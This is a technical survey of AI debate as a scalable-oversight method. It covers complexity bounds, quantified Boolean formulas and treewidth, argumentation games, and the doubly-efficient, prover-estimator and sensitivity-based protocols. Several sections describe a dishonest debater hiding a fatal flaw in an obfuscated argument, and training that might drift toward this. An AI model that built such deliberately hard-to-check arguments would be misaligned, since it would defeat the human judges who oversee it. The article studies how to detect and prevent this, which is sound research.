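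The competition also provides little evidence about the long, deliberately tangled transcripts that AI debaters trained to win might produce. A format in which each new statement addresses exactly one earlier statement would prevent such tangling, because the graph would always be a tree, with treewidth 1, even if some attacks were mutual. But a debater could then no longer use one statement to rebut two of the opponent's points, or to show that two of them contradict each other.

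## Proofs for debates in play: how hard it is to decide who wins

When each statement addresses one earlier statement, the transcript is easy to evaluate, but the debate can still be hard to play. Each debater has to choose among everything they could say, considering every possible reply, every answer to that reply, and so on. If the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm and the number and length of the statements are at most polynomial in the length of the question, deciding which debater can force a win is PSPACE-complete.

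With optimal debaters, a polynomial-time judge can decide problems in PSPACE rather than only those in P. But verifying that the debaters played optimally generally requires solving the PSPACE problem directly.

### Why debate decides exactly PSPACE

The theorem has an upper and a lower bound. The upper bound is that a computer with polynomial memory can always find the winner. Suppose a debate has 100 statements of 1,000 bits each. There are 2^100,000 possible transcripts, but a computer can go through them in order and store only the current one. For each turn, it keeps one bit that records whether it has found a winning choice for the speaker yet. Once it has tried every option at a turn, it passes the result to the previous turn and reuses the space. The search takes exponential time but only a little over 100,000 bits of memory.

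For the lower bound, Irving and colleagues prove that debate can solve every problem in PSPACE. They use a textbook theorem that any such problem can be translated into a question of the form "is there an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ ... such that H accepts?", where H is a polynomial-time algorithm. Alice chooses the "there is" values, Bob chooses the "for every" values, and H is the judge.

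Their example of simulating a long process helps show why this works. A computer with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ memory states, if its place in the program counts as part of the memory. If it halts, it does so within 2ᵐ steps, because repeating a state would trap it in a loop. Alice claims it ends with the answer "yes" and states what its memory contains halfway through. Bob says which half is wrong, and they keep halving the disputed part, as in the prime-counting debate, until a single step remains for the judge to check. With 1,000 bits of memory, the computation could take 10³⁰¹ steps, but the debate takes about 1,000 rounds. Irving and colleagues note that this version works only for deterministic processes.

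If the number of statements is fixed in advance, each additional statement adds a quantifier and raises the debate one level in the polynomial hierarchy. Irving and colleagues match each level with a way of training AI systems.

| Statements | Question | Class | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | reinforcement learning |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | two-round games |
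| n, fixed | n alternating quantifiers | ΣₙP | n-round games |
| polynomially many | alternating quantifiers, as many as statements | PSPACE | games of variable length |

Only switches between speakers count towards the level. Ten statements in a row from Alice have the same effect as one long statement.

### A formula played as a debate

A quantified Boolean formula might state that there is an x such that for every y there is a z that makes the clauses (x or y), (y or z) and (not y or not z) all true. Alice says that this formula is true and Bob says that it is false. Alice sets x, Bob sets y, Alice sets z, and the judge checks the clauses.

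| Alice's x | Bob's y | Alice's best z | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | all clauses true, Alice wins |
| true | false | true | all clauses true, Alice wins |
| false | true | false | all clauses true, Alice wins |
| false | false | either | (x or y) is false, Bob wins |

Alice can force a win by making x true and then setting z to the opposite of y, so the formula is true. If she carelessly makes x false and Bob makes y false, the judge will correctly find a false clause, and Bob will win even though his answer is wrong.

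The winner depends on the order of moves as well as the clauses. If Alice had to set z before Bob set y, Bob could always win by copying her value. If both variables were true, they would violate (not y or not z), and if both were false, they would violate (y or z).

With 100 variables, the judge still only has to check each clause once, although there are about 10³⁰ possible transcripts.

### Does the analogy fit a fallible judge?

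The theorem assumes a judge who never makes a mistake within the limits of polynomial time. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay published online with a long exchange of comments, argues that debate with a fallible judge may only reach NP. (Factored cognition is the idea that people can answer hard questions by splitting them into easier ones.)

The essay's author objects that the PSPACE argument requires the judge to accept a debater's claims about large computations until the opponent refutes them. Suppose a debate over the formula above produces the transcript "x is true", "y is true", "z is false". Judged on its merits, this transcript shows only that some values satisfy the clauses, which is the kind of fact that NP covers. To conclude that the quantified formula is true, the judge must also assume that Bob would have made y false if that had helped him. In the author's version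 of debate, the judge assesses each claim on its merits, and the later rounds serve only to expose dishonest arguments. The author says in the comments that the PSPACE capabilities are "eaten up by error correction".

On this view, even an NP problem takes more than one statement to settle. The author imagines a judge who has to approve a short route for a travelling salesman but unthinkingly accepts any route the AI calls "democratic" or "peaceful". An opponent can fix this by pointing out that the distance is wrong, as long as the judge understands the correction. The author therefore assumes that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation of what is wrong with it, and that every bad defeater has one too.

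A commenter named Rohin replied that the complexity analogy was never meant to suggest that people can run every polynomial-time algorithm. He sees it as a way to estimate roughly how much debate amplifies a judge's abilities, and does not think it proves anything about safety in messy situations. He also argued that an honest first speaker can always win if the right answer has a finite tree of supporting claims that the judge can check. The speaker states the claims directly below the answer in the tree, the opponent disputes one, and the speaker supports that one in the same way until they reach a claim that the judge can check alone.

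The author objected that the opponent might refuse to dispute any of the claims. If the first speaker gives a sound proof that 2 + 2 = 4, the opponent can reply that 2 + 3 = 6, that 3 is one more than 2, and that 2 + 2 must therefore be 5. If the debate turns to why 2 + 3 = 6, the opponent can give another argument of the same kind, and so on without end. Rohin suggested forcing each side to attack the other's claims, or exploring both sides' arguments in parallel, which would take twice as much work. The author accepted that Rohin's argument holds for debates that must follow the first speaker's claims. The formal theorem avoids this difficulty because its rules specify exactly what Bob may do on each turn, such as choosing a value for y.

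They also disagreed about scoring. The essay proposes giving a debater one point for a convincing defeater and taking two from a debater whose argument is defeated. A debater with no honest reply left should then concede, because a lie would gain one point and probably lose two. Rohin pointed out that the same penalty might deter honest objections. If the chance of a convincing but dishonest reply is p, an objection earns 1 − 2p points on average, so it raises the debater's score only if p is below one half. The author agreed that this was a serious problem, and later conceded that the rule's supposed advantage required strange assumptions under which debate as a whole looks doomed. Rohin conceded that the essay's assumption about defeaters does not imply that every correct answer has a tree of checkable claims. The author's counterexample was the question of what Plato ate two days before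 he met Socrates, which has a correct answer that no argument could establish.

By the end they agreed that no scoring rule can make honesty the only stable strategy in the worst case, where every argument, including every honest one, has a defeater that convinces the judge, because nothing in the game then distinguishes honest arguments from dishonest ones. In an argument graph, every argument would have an attacker, so the grounded extension would be empty. The author still hopes that honest defeaters are easier to find during training.

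The PSPACE theorem assumes that the losing side had no better move, which a human judge can't verify from the transcript. The essay's NP claim identifies this assumption, though the claim is not a theorem because the essay doesn't precisely model the judge's errors.

### A tree too large to write down

The results on treewidth don't offer a way around PSPACE-completeness, because they apply to a tree that nobody writes down. The tree of all possible debates has treewidth 1, and the grounded procedure evaluates any tree in time linear in the size of the whole tree.

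The algorithms in the previous two sections take an explicit graph as input, with every argument and attack listed. In a debate, the input is the question, the limit on statements and the judge's instructions. These determine the tree but are much smaller than it. For a formula with 100 variables, the input might fit on one page, while the tree has over 10³⁰ nodes. A computer that evaluated a billion nodes per second would need about 80 trillion years to evaluate them all. The same problem can therefore be easy relative to the size of the tree and PSPACE-complete relative to the size of the rules.

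A clever search can skip much of the tree, because proving that Alice wins requires only one good move at each of her turns. But if Bob sets 50 of the variables, the search still has to check up to about 10¹⁵ combinations of his choices, even if it always tries Alice's best move first.

### Why the formula's treewidth doesn't help

Since the tree is too large, we might work with the formula, which is small. We usually link two variables if they share a clause and measure the treewidth of the resulting graph. When one player sets every variable, the problem is ordinary satisfiability, which can be solved in polynomial time if the treewidth is bounded.

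Low treewidth doesn't help when there are two players. The formula above links x to y and y to z, so its treewidth is 1. If Alice must set z before y, the graph stays the same, but Bob wins. The intuitive reason, according to Ganian and Gründel's *Bilateral Treewidth for QBF* (2026), is that treewidth ignores who sets each variable and when.

Atserias and Oliva (2013), in *Bounded-width QBF is PSPACE-complete*, proved that for some constant w, quantified formulas of treewidth at most w are as hard as quantified formulas in general. This holds even if the bags of the decomposition form a single line. Their proof repeatedly rewrites a formula to reduce its width while preserving the winner. Each rewriting does three things:

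1. It gives every occurrence of a variable its own copy. If x appears in 20 clauses, the player who used to set x now sets 20 copies.
2. It adds variables that scan the clauses from left to right and record whether each one contains a true literal. At each point, the scan only has to remember a few bits.
3. It lets each player point to two copies and accuse the other of giving the same variable different values. The scan checks the accusation by comparing the variables' index numbers and the two values.

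Alice wins if she catches Bob in an inconsistency, or if her own copies are consistent and every clause is true. A player with a winning strategy in the old game also has one in the new game, because inconsistent copies only help the opponent.

The width falls because the scan needs only a variable's index, whose length in bits grows with the logarithm of the number of variables. If the original clauses connect groups of n variables, the new ones connect groups of roughly a constant times log n. Repeating the process soon brings the width down to a constant, and ten repetitions would be enough even for a formula with 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ variables. A formula of size S with N variables grows to at most S × N × log N, so the whole translation takes polynomial time.

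The accusations in the third step work like cross-examination. Links between distant clauses are reflected in the original formula's width. Each clause in the new formula involves only nearby variables, but a player must still make distant choices agree or risk an accusation. A debate could be hard to decide in the same way even if each statement directly concerned only its neighbours, because an opponent could quote any two statements against each other.

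### Limiting the number of alternations

Chen proved in 2004 that the problem becomes tractable if the treewidth and the number of alternations between the players are both bounded. *Lower Bounds for QBFs of Bounded Treewidth* (Fichte, Hecher and Pfandler, 2019) gives the running time of his algorithm as a polynomial in the size of the formula, multiplied by a tower of exponentials with the treewidth at the top. The height of the tower is the number of quantifier blocks, which in a debate is the number of turns. The table gives the value of the tower without the constants that a real algorithm would add.

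| Turns | Treewidth 2 | Treewidth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 16 | 256 |
| 3 | 65,536 | about 10⁷⁷ |
| 4 | a number with 19,729 digits | a number with about 10⁷⁶ digits |

A much better algorithm is unlikely. *Fixed-Parameter Hierarchies inside PSPACE* (Pan and Vardi, 2006) proved that no tower of fixed height can bound the dependence on the two parameters unless P equals NP. Fichte and colleagues showed that under the exponential time hypothesis, each added turn requires another level of the tower in the worst case. Their proof translates a formula into one with one more quantifier block and exponentially smaller treewidth. Atserias and Oliva use the same exchange of width for moves.

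AI debates usually have a small, fixed number of turns, so in principle they are tractable. This helps little in practice for a debate of six turns, because its tower is already astronomically large at treewidth 2.

Some stricter measures of structure work for any number of turns. *Treewidth with a Quantifier Alternation Revisited* (2017) gives an algorithm whose running time is double exponential in the size of the formula's vertex cover, a set of variables that includes at least one from every linked pair. In the three-variable formula, y alone is a vertex cover. A debate would have a small vertex cover if its statements interacted only through a few central ones.

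Other measures take the order of play into account. One that Ganian and Gründel discuss, respectful treewidth, is based on eliminating variables in reverse order, starting with the last move. Suppose each statement in a debate matters only in relation to the statement just before it. The algorithm can then check, for every possible second-to-last statement, whether the last speaker has a winning reply, and work backwards through the earlier turns. With 100 turns and 1,000 possible statements at each turn, this takes about 100 million comparisons.

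The links must follow the order of play. In *The Complexity of Quantified Constraint Satisfaction Problems Under Structural Restrictions*, Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello proved that if menu size has no fixed limit, the problem is PSPACE-hard even when the links form a tree. Prefix pathwidth works forwards instead, and lets the algorithm forget a variable only after every variable it depends on has appeared. Ganian and Gründel combine the two approaches in a measure called bilateral treewidth, which is a small constant for some formulas on which the earlier measures are large. All these algorithms need a suitable decomposition as input.

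Natural-language debate fits this easy case poorly. There are far too many possible paragraphs to list, and debate depends on holding the debaters to what they said earlier. Letting Bob quote Alice's first answer against her ninth statement creates the kind of long-range link that greatly increases the computation needed to work backwards.

### Games from argumentation theory

Formal argumentation has its own dispute games, most of which use an explicit graph, and this makes their strategies much simpler than those for quantified formulas. Jha and colleagues define a strategy as a function that gives each argument at most one of its attackers as the reply, so a complete strategy for a graph of 100 arguments is a list of at most 100 entries. In a quantified formula, a move can depend on everything the opponent has done so far. If Alice and Bob take turns setting 100 variables, a table giving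 her last move for every way Bob could have played has hundreds of trillions of entries. AI debate resembles the formula more closely, because the judge reads the whole transcript and the best reply depends on what both sides have already said.

In *Two Party Immediate Response Disputes*, Dunne and Bench-Capon study the efficiency of games on finite graphs where the players take turns attacking the opponent's most recent argument. For a fixed graph, deciding that an argument belongs to no admissible set is coNP-complete. If a dispute of polynomial length could always prove this, its transcript would be a short witness, and NP would equal coNP. Most specialists doubt that NP equals coNP, so some graphs probably require disputes longer than any polynomial in the size of the graph.

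In these disputes, as in AI debate, the players strictly alternate turns and focus on a single line of argument. An AI debate can stay short because its transcript is only evidence about the tree, but a dispute meant to prove rejection has to cover every defence.

*Grounded discussion.* In the game for grounded semantics described earlier, the proponent must be ready for every line of play, and there can be exponentially many. Suppose an argument has two attackers, and a third argument attacks both of them. That third argument also has two attackers with a common attacker, and the pattern repeats for 20 layers. The graph has only 61 arguments but over a million lines of play, because the opponent has two choices at each layer.

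Caminada's *A Discussion Game for Grounded Semantics* presents a game in which a single win by the proponent proves that the argument is in the grounded extension. The number of moves is linear in the number of arguments in the proponent's defence. This is in large part because once the opponent has conceded that an argument stands, the players don't have to examine it again when another line of discussion leads back to it.

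This game, like AI debate, has two opposed players, and the proponent can win without the opponent's cooperation. But unlike in debate, anyone can trust the transcript without knowing how skilled the players were, provided the defence is small enough to state. Alice's defence in the tree for a 100-variable formula needs a reply to every sequence of choices Bob could make, so even a linear number of moves would be in the hundreds of trillions.

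In strategic argumentation, the players share the facts and some rules of inference, but each also has private arguments that the other doesn't know. Revealing all of them can be a mistake. Suppose Alice wants to show that the passport won't arrive in time, and knows that the passport office has just switched to a new computer system. The switch explains the current backlog, which helps her, but it also suggests that new applications will go through quickly. If she has 30 private arguments, she could reveal about a billion different combinations of them.

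*Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (2013) proves that choosing which rules to play at a given move is NP-complete, even when the consequences of a set of rules can be computed in polynomial time. The difficulty therefore comes from choosing what to say. The problem is NP-complete rather than PSPACE-complete because it concerns a single move and doesn't require the player to plan for every sequence of replies, which a player who doesn't know the opponent's arguments couldn't do.

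In AI debate, too, opponents choose what to reveal, and a debater may do better by leaving out something true. But in the usual model of AI debate, both debaters see the same question and could in principle find all the same arguments, so neither has private arguments. Real debaters have limited computing power, though, and Irving and colleagues note that this can make a game of perfect information behave like one of imperfect information. An argument that Alice can find and Bob can't is in effect private to her.

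## Proofs for protocols: how little the judge needs to check

The judge has to check very little in the prime-counting debate, but the debate works only if Bob always knows which half of Alice's count is false. A debater with unlimited computing power would know, but a real AI system might not. Much of the recent theory of debate is about how to handle that case.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, reported on tests of debate with human debaters and judges. They fixed several problems in the rules but found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They had no remedy for these "obfuscated arguments".

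*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) explains the problem with an example from number theory. Let x be the product of two huge primes that nobody has revealed. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into 100 intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor of x. At most two of these 100 claims are false.

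Bob knows that Alice is wrong, because the Miller-Rabin test quickly shows that x is not prime. But the test doesn't produce a factor, and Bob would need one to identify a false interval. Nobody knows how to factor such numbers efficiently, and the security of RSA depends on this. If Bob guesses, he has at most a 2% chance of choosing an interval that contains a factor, and Alice then splits the interval he chose into another 100. After three rounds, the chance that he is still challenging a false claim is at most two in a million.

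Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, but she only needs to know how to divide up a range of numbers. In a graph of everything the debaters could say, the statement "this number divides x" would attack her claim, and nothing would attack that statement. The graph of the actual transcript lacks this attack because neither debater could find it, so her false claim stands.

The judge can't side with Bob whenever he says there is a mistake somewhere, because if x were prime, a dishonest Bob could say the same about Alice's correct list. In this example Bob could show the judge his test result, but this form of debate gives him no turn to do so, and many questions have no such test. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that obfuscated arguments arose naturally in the human tests, and suspect that training could drift towards them.

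### Doubly-efficient debate

One way to prevent obfuscation is to make Alice write out every step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, treat a task as a list of instructions that takes T steps to carry out. Some steps are ordinary computation and others call for a human judgment, modelled as an oracle call. The basic protocol has three moves:

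1. Alice carries out the instructions and writes down all T steps. Where the instructions call for a human judgment, she predicts it.
2. Bob reads the steps and either accepts them or names one that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step only.

An honest Bob can find a mistake because each step is either a small computation or a question whose human answer he can predict. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Both debaters do about T log T work, and the number of human-judgment queries does not depend on T. For a long legal contract, human raters would need to read only a small, fixed number of sentences.

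The protocol uses cross-examination, which lets a debater or the judge question separate copies of a debater that can't communicate with one another. This is easy with a language model, because one can query it again with the earlier messages removed. Cross-examination means the judge doesn't have to read the whole transcript. Without it, the judge's work grows with the amount of memory the task needs.

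The need for two debaters is less obvious. Complexity theory has results in which one untrusted prover convinces a weak verifier, but they require a precisely defined task and fail when the task includes calls to a black box such as human judgment. However, *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) notes that a debate with an efficient honest opponent can be turned into an argument by a single prover with the same guarantees, if cheaters have limited computing time. Intuitively, a judge with enough time could play Bob's part, so Bob's main contribution would be to save the judge work.

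Human raters often give different answers to the same question, so the 2023 paper also covers random oracles. In its example, a researcher wants a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn that excludes any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice excludes one study and claims that three quarters of raters would see such a flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge polls raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

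Later steps may depend on the answer, so the debaters have to draw an answer at random with the stated probability. Each names a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part. If either debater chooses at random, the result is random, so neither can rig it.

Alice could bias every probability slightly. An error of 1/T at each of T steps is nearly impossible to detect, but the errors can add up to a large change in the final answer. The theorem therefore assumes that the task is K-Lipschitz, which means that if the probability of each human judgment changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than Kδ. The judge then needs a number of queries proportional to K². This saves human effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T, and for some tasks K is as large as T.

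The constant can also be large. In the published protocol, the judge estimates one probability from 192 × (150K)² × log 100 samples. For K = 1 this is about 20 million human judgments, because the judge has to detect an error of one part in 600. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem with the Lean proof assistant, using different constants. A practical version could probably tolerate larger errors and ask far fewer people, but the formula shows that a protocol with an asymptotic guarantee can still require an impractical number of judgments.

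The larger limitation is that the debate needs a transcript humans could check. A coding system would have to document why every piece of its program works, in enough detail to answer any criticism in advance. An AI system may also reach a correct answer by a method that has no reasonably short version humans can check. Both debaters have to predict human judgments accurately, because human raters answer only the judge's queries, and only during training. After training, users accept Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

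### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol goes back to splitting claims into sub-claims, so nobody has to write out the full argument. Bob now only has to estimate how likely each sub-claim is to be true, rather than find the mistake, and Alice has to show where his estimates are wrong.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward if her answer matches a random draw with that probability.
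2. Alice says whether Bob's current probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim in turn, and a trusted source of randomness draws a true-or-false answer from it. He may take the earlier draws into account. An agreed rule combines the answers into a verdict on the claim.
4. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the debate continues with it.
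5. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the random verdict.

Suppose Bob gives a claim a probability of 0.9 and Alice says this is too high. She gains 0.9 if the verdict is false and loses 0.1 if it is true. If Bob's estimates for the sub-claims also imply a 90% chance that the verdict is true, her expected gain is 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0. She can expect to profit only by finding an inconsistency and correctly saying whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.

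This removes the benefit of obfuscation. If Alice offers 100 intervals and neither debater can tell which one contains a factor, Bob gives each a 1% chance of containing it. Whichever interval Alice picks is almost certainly free of factors, so Bob's estimate is off by about one percentage point. If she splits that interval into 100 again, his next error is about one hundredth of a percentage point. Since her reward is proportional to the error, she gains almost nothing.

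An honest Alice must also be able to win, and this requires stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a split stable if changing every sub-claim's probability by less than ε changes the probability of the verdict by less than some fraction of ε (one half in their main theorem). An argument with 99 necessary steps is not stable. If Bob gives each true step a probability of 99%, the chance that all 99 hold drops to about 37%, so he can reject a correct conclusion while being only slightly wrong about each step. The same small errors hardly matter if the conclusion needs only a majority of the steps to hold.

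If the argument is stable and Bob lies, he must eventually either contradict himself or face the human judgment. The stakes rise in each round so that Alice's gain at that point outweighs her earlier losses. For ε = 0.1, the stakes rise by a factor of 80 per round.

The asymmetry favours safety. If an argument is unstable, an honest Alice may lose with a correct answer, but a dishonest Alice still can't expect to win. The protocol doesn't distinguish an obfuscated argument from a correct but unstable one, and it favours Bob in both cases.

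Alice can sometimes make a delicate argument stable by supporting each step with many independent pieces of evidence and going with the majority. But safety then depends on the evidence being independent. Ten studies that reuse one faulty data set would share its error and outnumber the correct evidence. The protocol can't check independence, so the judge has to establish it some other way.

For any strategy of Alice's, the theorem provides a Bob who holds her average reward down. As the question grows, he needs only modestly more computation than she does, but the bound also contains the factor 2²ᑫ, where q is the fan-out, because he keeps track of every combination of answers to the sub-claims. This factor is about a million for a fan-out of 10 and about 4 × 10⁵⁹ for 99. The theorem's own fan-out is proportional to c(8/ε)ᶜ for an argument of about nᶜ steps. With c = 2 and ε = 0.1, that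 expression equals 12,800, and a fan-out of that size gives a factor with over 7,000 digits. These are upper bounds, so a Bob who needs less computation may exist, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one.

The proof shows that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, but it doesn't give a usable way to find his strategy either. It constructs the strategy by repeatedly correcting Bob's probabilities wherever Alice can distinguish them from the truth. Each correction requires knowing the true answers, so nobody can run the procedure, and we have to find the strategy through training instead.

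The guarantee applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then plays his best response to it. If the arguments are stable and Alice can answer all the sub-claims, she is right with probability above 1 − 4ε over the distribution of questions. For ε = 0.1 this bound is only 60%, and a smaller ε makes the fan-out much larger. The new protocol gives a stronger training signal because flaws are caught in fewer debates. If checking an argument takes nᶜ steps and Bob picks sub-claims at random, he may need about nᶜ debates to catch a flaw, while the new protocol needs on the order of n. For n = 1,000 and c = 2, that means about a thousand debates instead of a million.

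### Fractional block sensitivity

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of stable arguments with simpler rules. Bob can reject any split that is too sensitive to mistakes. Otherwise, he checks a sub-claim at random.

In their example, Alice defends a statistical assumption by citing published papers, and both sides agree that the assumption is justified if most of the papers are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and she says that 66 of them qualify. If the assumption is unjustified, at most 49 qualify, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Without knowing anything about the papers, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of choosing a false claim.

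If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 qualify, a single false claim could change the result, and Bob's chance falls to 2%. The protocol would let him reject this argument as too sensitive.

To extend this to any rule, let f be the rule that combines the answers and z the list of answers that Alice gives. A block is a set of sub-claims, and it is sensitive if reversing all of her answers in it would change the result of f. The fractional block sensitivity ρ is the solution of a linear program, which gives each sensitive block B a weight w(B):

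- maximise the sum of all w(B)
- subject to w(B) ≥ 0 for every sensitive block, and a total weight of at most 1 for the blocks that contain any one sub-claim.

Dividing the weights by their sum ρ gives a probability distribution over the ways in which Alice could be fatally wrong. If we draw one of these ways from the distribution, each sub-claim is false with probability at most 1/ρ. When ρ is large, Alice can therefore make a fatal mistake while any given sub-claim is very unlikely to be false.

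The dual program describes Bob's side of the same contest. It gives each sub-claim i a weight t(i):

- minimise the sum of all t(i)
- subject to t(i) ≥ 0 for every sub-claim, and a total weight of at least 1 within every sensitive block.

By a standard theorem, both programs have the same optimum, ρ. If Bob picks sub-claim i with probability t(i)/ρ, he hits each sensitive block with probability at least 1/ρ.

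In the 66-paper case, the optimal weights are 1/17 for each of the 66 and zero for the rest, since every sensitive block contains at least 17 of the 66. The total is 66/17.

| Rule | Alice's claim | False claims needed to change the result | ρ | Bob's chance of hitting one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 66 of 99 hold | 17 | about 3.9 | at least 26% |
| Majority | 50 of 99 hold | 1 | 50 | at least 2% |
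| All must hold (AND) | 99 of 99 hold | 1 | 99 | at least 1% |

When a conclusion is the AND of its sub-claims and Alice says they all hold, ρ always equals the fan-out. (Fan-out differs from treewidth, which is 1 for any tree of sub-claims.) If Alice instead says the conclusion is false because one particular step fails, Bob only has to check that step, so ρ is 1.

The program matters most when the sub-claims are unequally important. Suppose a conclusion requires a document to be authentic and most of nine witnesses to be truthful, and Alice says that all ten sub-claims hold. The conclusion fails if the document is forged or if at least five witnesses are lying. The optimal weights are 1 for the document and 1/5 for each witness, so ρ is 2.8. Bob checks the document 36% of the time and each witness about 7% of the time. If he chose evenly among the ten sub-claims, he would check the document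 only 10% of the time.

### Catching a false claim

A debate of depth d starts with Alice's answer to the question. Each round then works like this:

1. Alice splits the current claim into sub-claims and answers each of them. She loses at once if the rule applied to these answers doesn't give her stated answer to the claim.
2. Bob computes the fractional block sensitivity of her answers. She loses at once if it is above the agreed limit ρ.
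3. Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using the weights from the dual program, and the debate continues with it.

After d rounds, the judge answers the remaining question. Alice wins if her answer matches.

An honest Alice never loses if she has a suitable way to split the claims. If her answer is false but she passes the first check, at least one of her answers to the sub-claims must be false, because correct answers would have produced the correct result. Reversing exactly the false answers would make all the answers correct and change the result, so the set of false answers is a sensitive block. By the dual program, the weights in this block total at least 1. The second check ensures that all the weights total at most ρ, so Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

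If he does, Alice must defend another false answer one level down. The same reasoning applies in each of the d rounds, so a false answer loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, whatever strategy she uses.

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, one debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1/64. An honest Alice never loses, so a single loss in a series of debates shows that she was dishonest. Running the debate 293 times catches a false answer with probability at least 99%. In general, about ρᵈ log n repetitions reduce the chance of missing a false answer to an inverse polynomial in n. For comparison, a full tree with fan-out 99 and depth 3 has 99³ = 970,299 questions at the bottom.

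The saving comes entirely from the argument's robustness. With AND at every split, ρᵈ is also 970,299, and sampling would take about 4.5 million debates to reach 99%, which is worse than checking everything once. Smaller splits don't help, because a binary AND tree with a million leaves has ρ = 2 but a depth of 20, and 2²⁰ is about a million.

The obfuscated primality argument fails the second check because all 100 intervals must be free of factors, which makes its ρ 100. It fails even when x is prime, so an honest Alice has to find a better argument. She can use the Miller-Rabin test, which tries x against many numbers, called bases. An odd composite number fails for at least three quarters of them, so a false claim that x passes for every base is wrong for most of the bases Bob could check. Other true claims may have only fragile proofs, and the protocol can't establish those claims efficiently.

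Ordinary acyclic argument graphs are fragile in this sense, because one attacker that stands defeats an argument. If an argument has 99 attackers, ρ is 99. To show that one attacker falls, Alice needs to name only one counterattack that stands, so ρ is 1 at that level. In a three-level debate the product is 99 × 1 × 99 = 9,801, far below 970,299 but far above 64. The graphs with joint attacks described earlier, in which several objections must hold together, would suit this protocol better.

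Li and colleagues improve on prover-estimator debate with a guarantee that holds for every individual question instead of on average. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning that each debater does best by following the protocol whatever the other does. They expect this to make training more stable. Bob's strategy no longer has to be learned in training, because it can be calculated explicitly. The calculation is easy for symmetrical rules such as majority, but for an arbitrary rule the dual program can have up to 2ᑫ constraints, one per block. The protocol is less like a debate as a result, since Bob never rebuts anything and only decides what to check.

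| | Doubly-efficient | Prover-estimator | Fractional block sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses what to examine | Bob, who knows the mistake | Alice | Bob, at random |
| Requirement | full human-checkable transcript of T steps | stable splits | splits with sensitivity at most ρ |
| Main cost | about T log T work per debater | exponential in fan-out for Bob | about ρᵈ log n debates |
| Human judgments | constant number | one per debate | one per debate |
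| Guarantee | every question | average over questions | every question |

### Why no protocol of this kind can do better

Li and colleagues also prove that the ρᵈ in their query count is unavoidable. They treat an honest Bob and the judge as one checker, show this checker the whole tree of sub-claims, and let it question Alice freely. If every split has sensitivity at least ρ, a checker that errs with probability at most δ needs at least (1 − 2δ)ρᵈ oracle queries. For ρ = 4, d = 3 and δ = 0.01, the minimum is 63 queries.

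The proof uses the first linear program to show that a checker making too few queries can fail. A checker that makes m queries has to spread them over the questions at the bottom of the tree. A fatal mistake can also be spread thinly over those questions, so there is always some sensitive block that the checker looks at with probability at most m/ρᵈ. If a second judge gives the opposite answers in that block and the same answers everywhere else, the correct verdict changes, but a checker that never looks inside the block can't tell the two judges apart.

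This lower bound is consistent with the constant number of human judgments in doubly-efficient debate, because it counts Bob's predictions of the judge's answers as well as the judge's own answers. In doubly-efficient debate the human may answer only one question, but Bob first goes through all 970,299. The theorem sets a minimum on the searching that the debaters and the judge do in total, not on the human's share.

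The bound assumes that all the questions at the bottom are different and that human judgment is a black box, so the only way to learn an answer is to ask for it. Li and colleagues note that single-prover proofs became far more powerful once theorists dropped the black-box assumption, but doing the same here would amount to reading the code of human judgment. A weaker assumption may be enough. They cite Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), who obtain efficient single-prover proofs when the oracle has a certain algebraic structure, or when errors in a small fraction of the oracle's answers don't change the result. The second condition is a special case of low sensitivity. If changing the result takes errors in at least a fraction δ of the answers, ρ is at most 1/δ.

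### How many bits the judge must read

Even a judge who answers only one question must read some of a long transcript to find it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a verifier must read, from the input and the transcript together, to decide a debate correctly. The debaters have unlimited computing power, and only the bits read count, not the length of the transcript.

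Suppose a logical circuit with a million gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts or gives the number of a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs, which takes 20 bits. The verifier reads those bits, then the gate's output and its two inputs. In general, the verifier reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits for a circuit with s gates, or 23 in this case. For shallow circuits, the debaters can instead trace a path from the output back to a single input bit, and the verifier reads one bit for each layer plus the final input.

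The lower bound comes from counting. A verifier that reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on what it has read so far, can read fewer than 2ˡ different bits across all possible runs. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the verifier must be able to read each of them in some run, so ℓ must be at least log₂ n. Letting the verifier use randomness and make occasional errors lowers this bound by at most 3.

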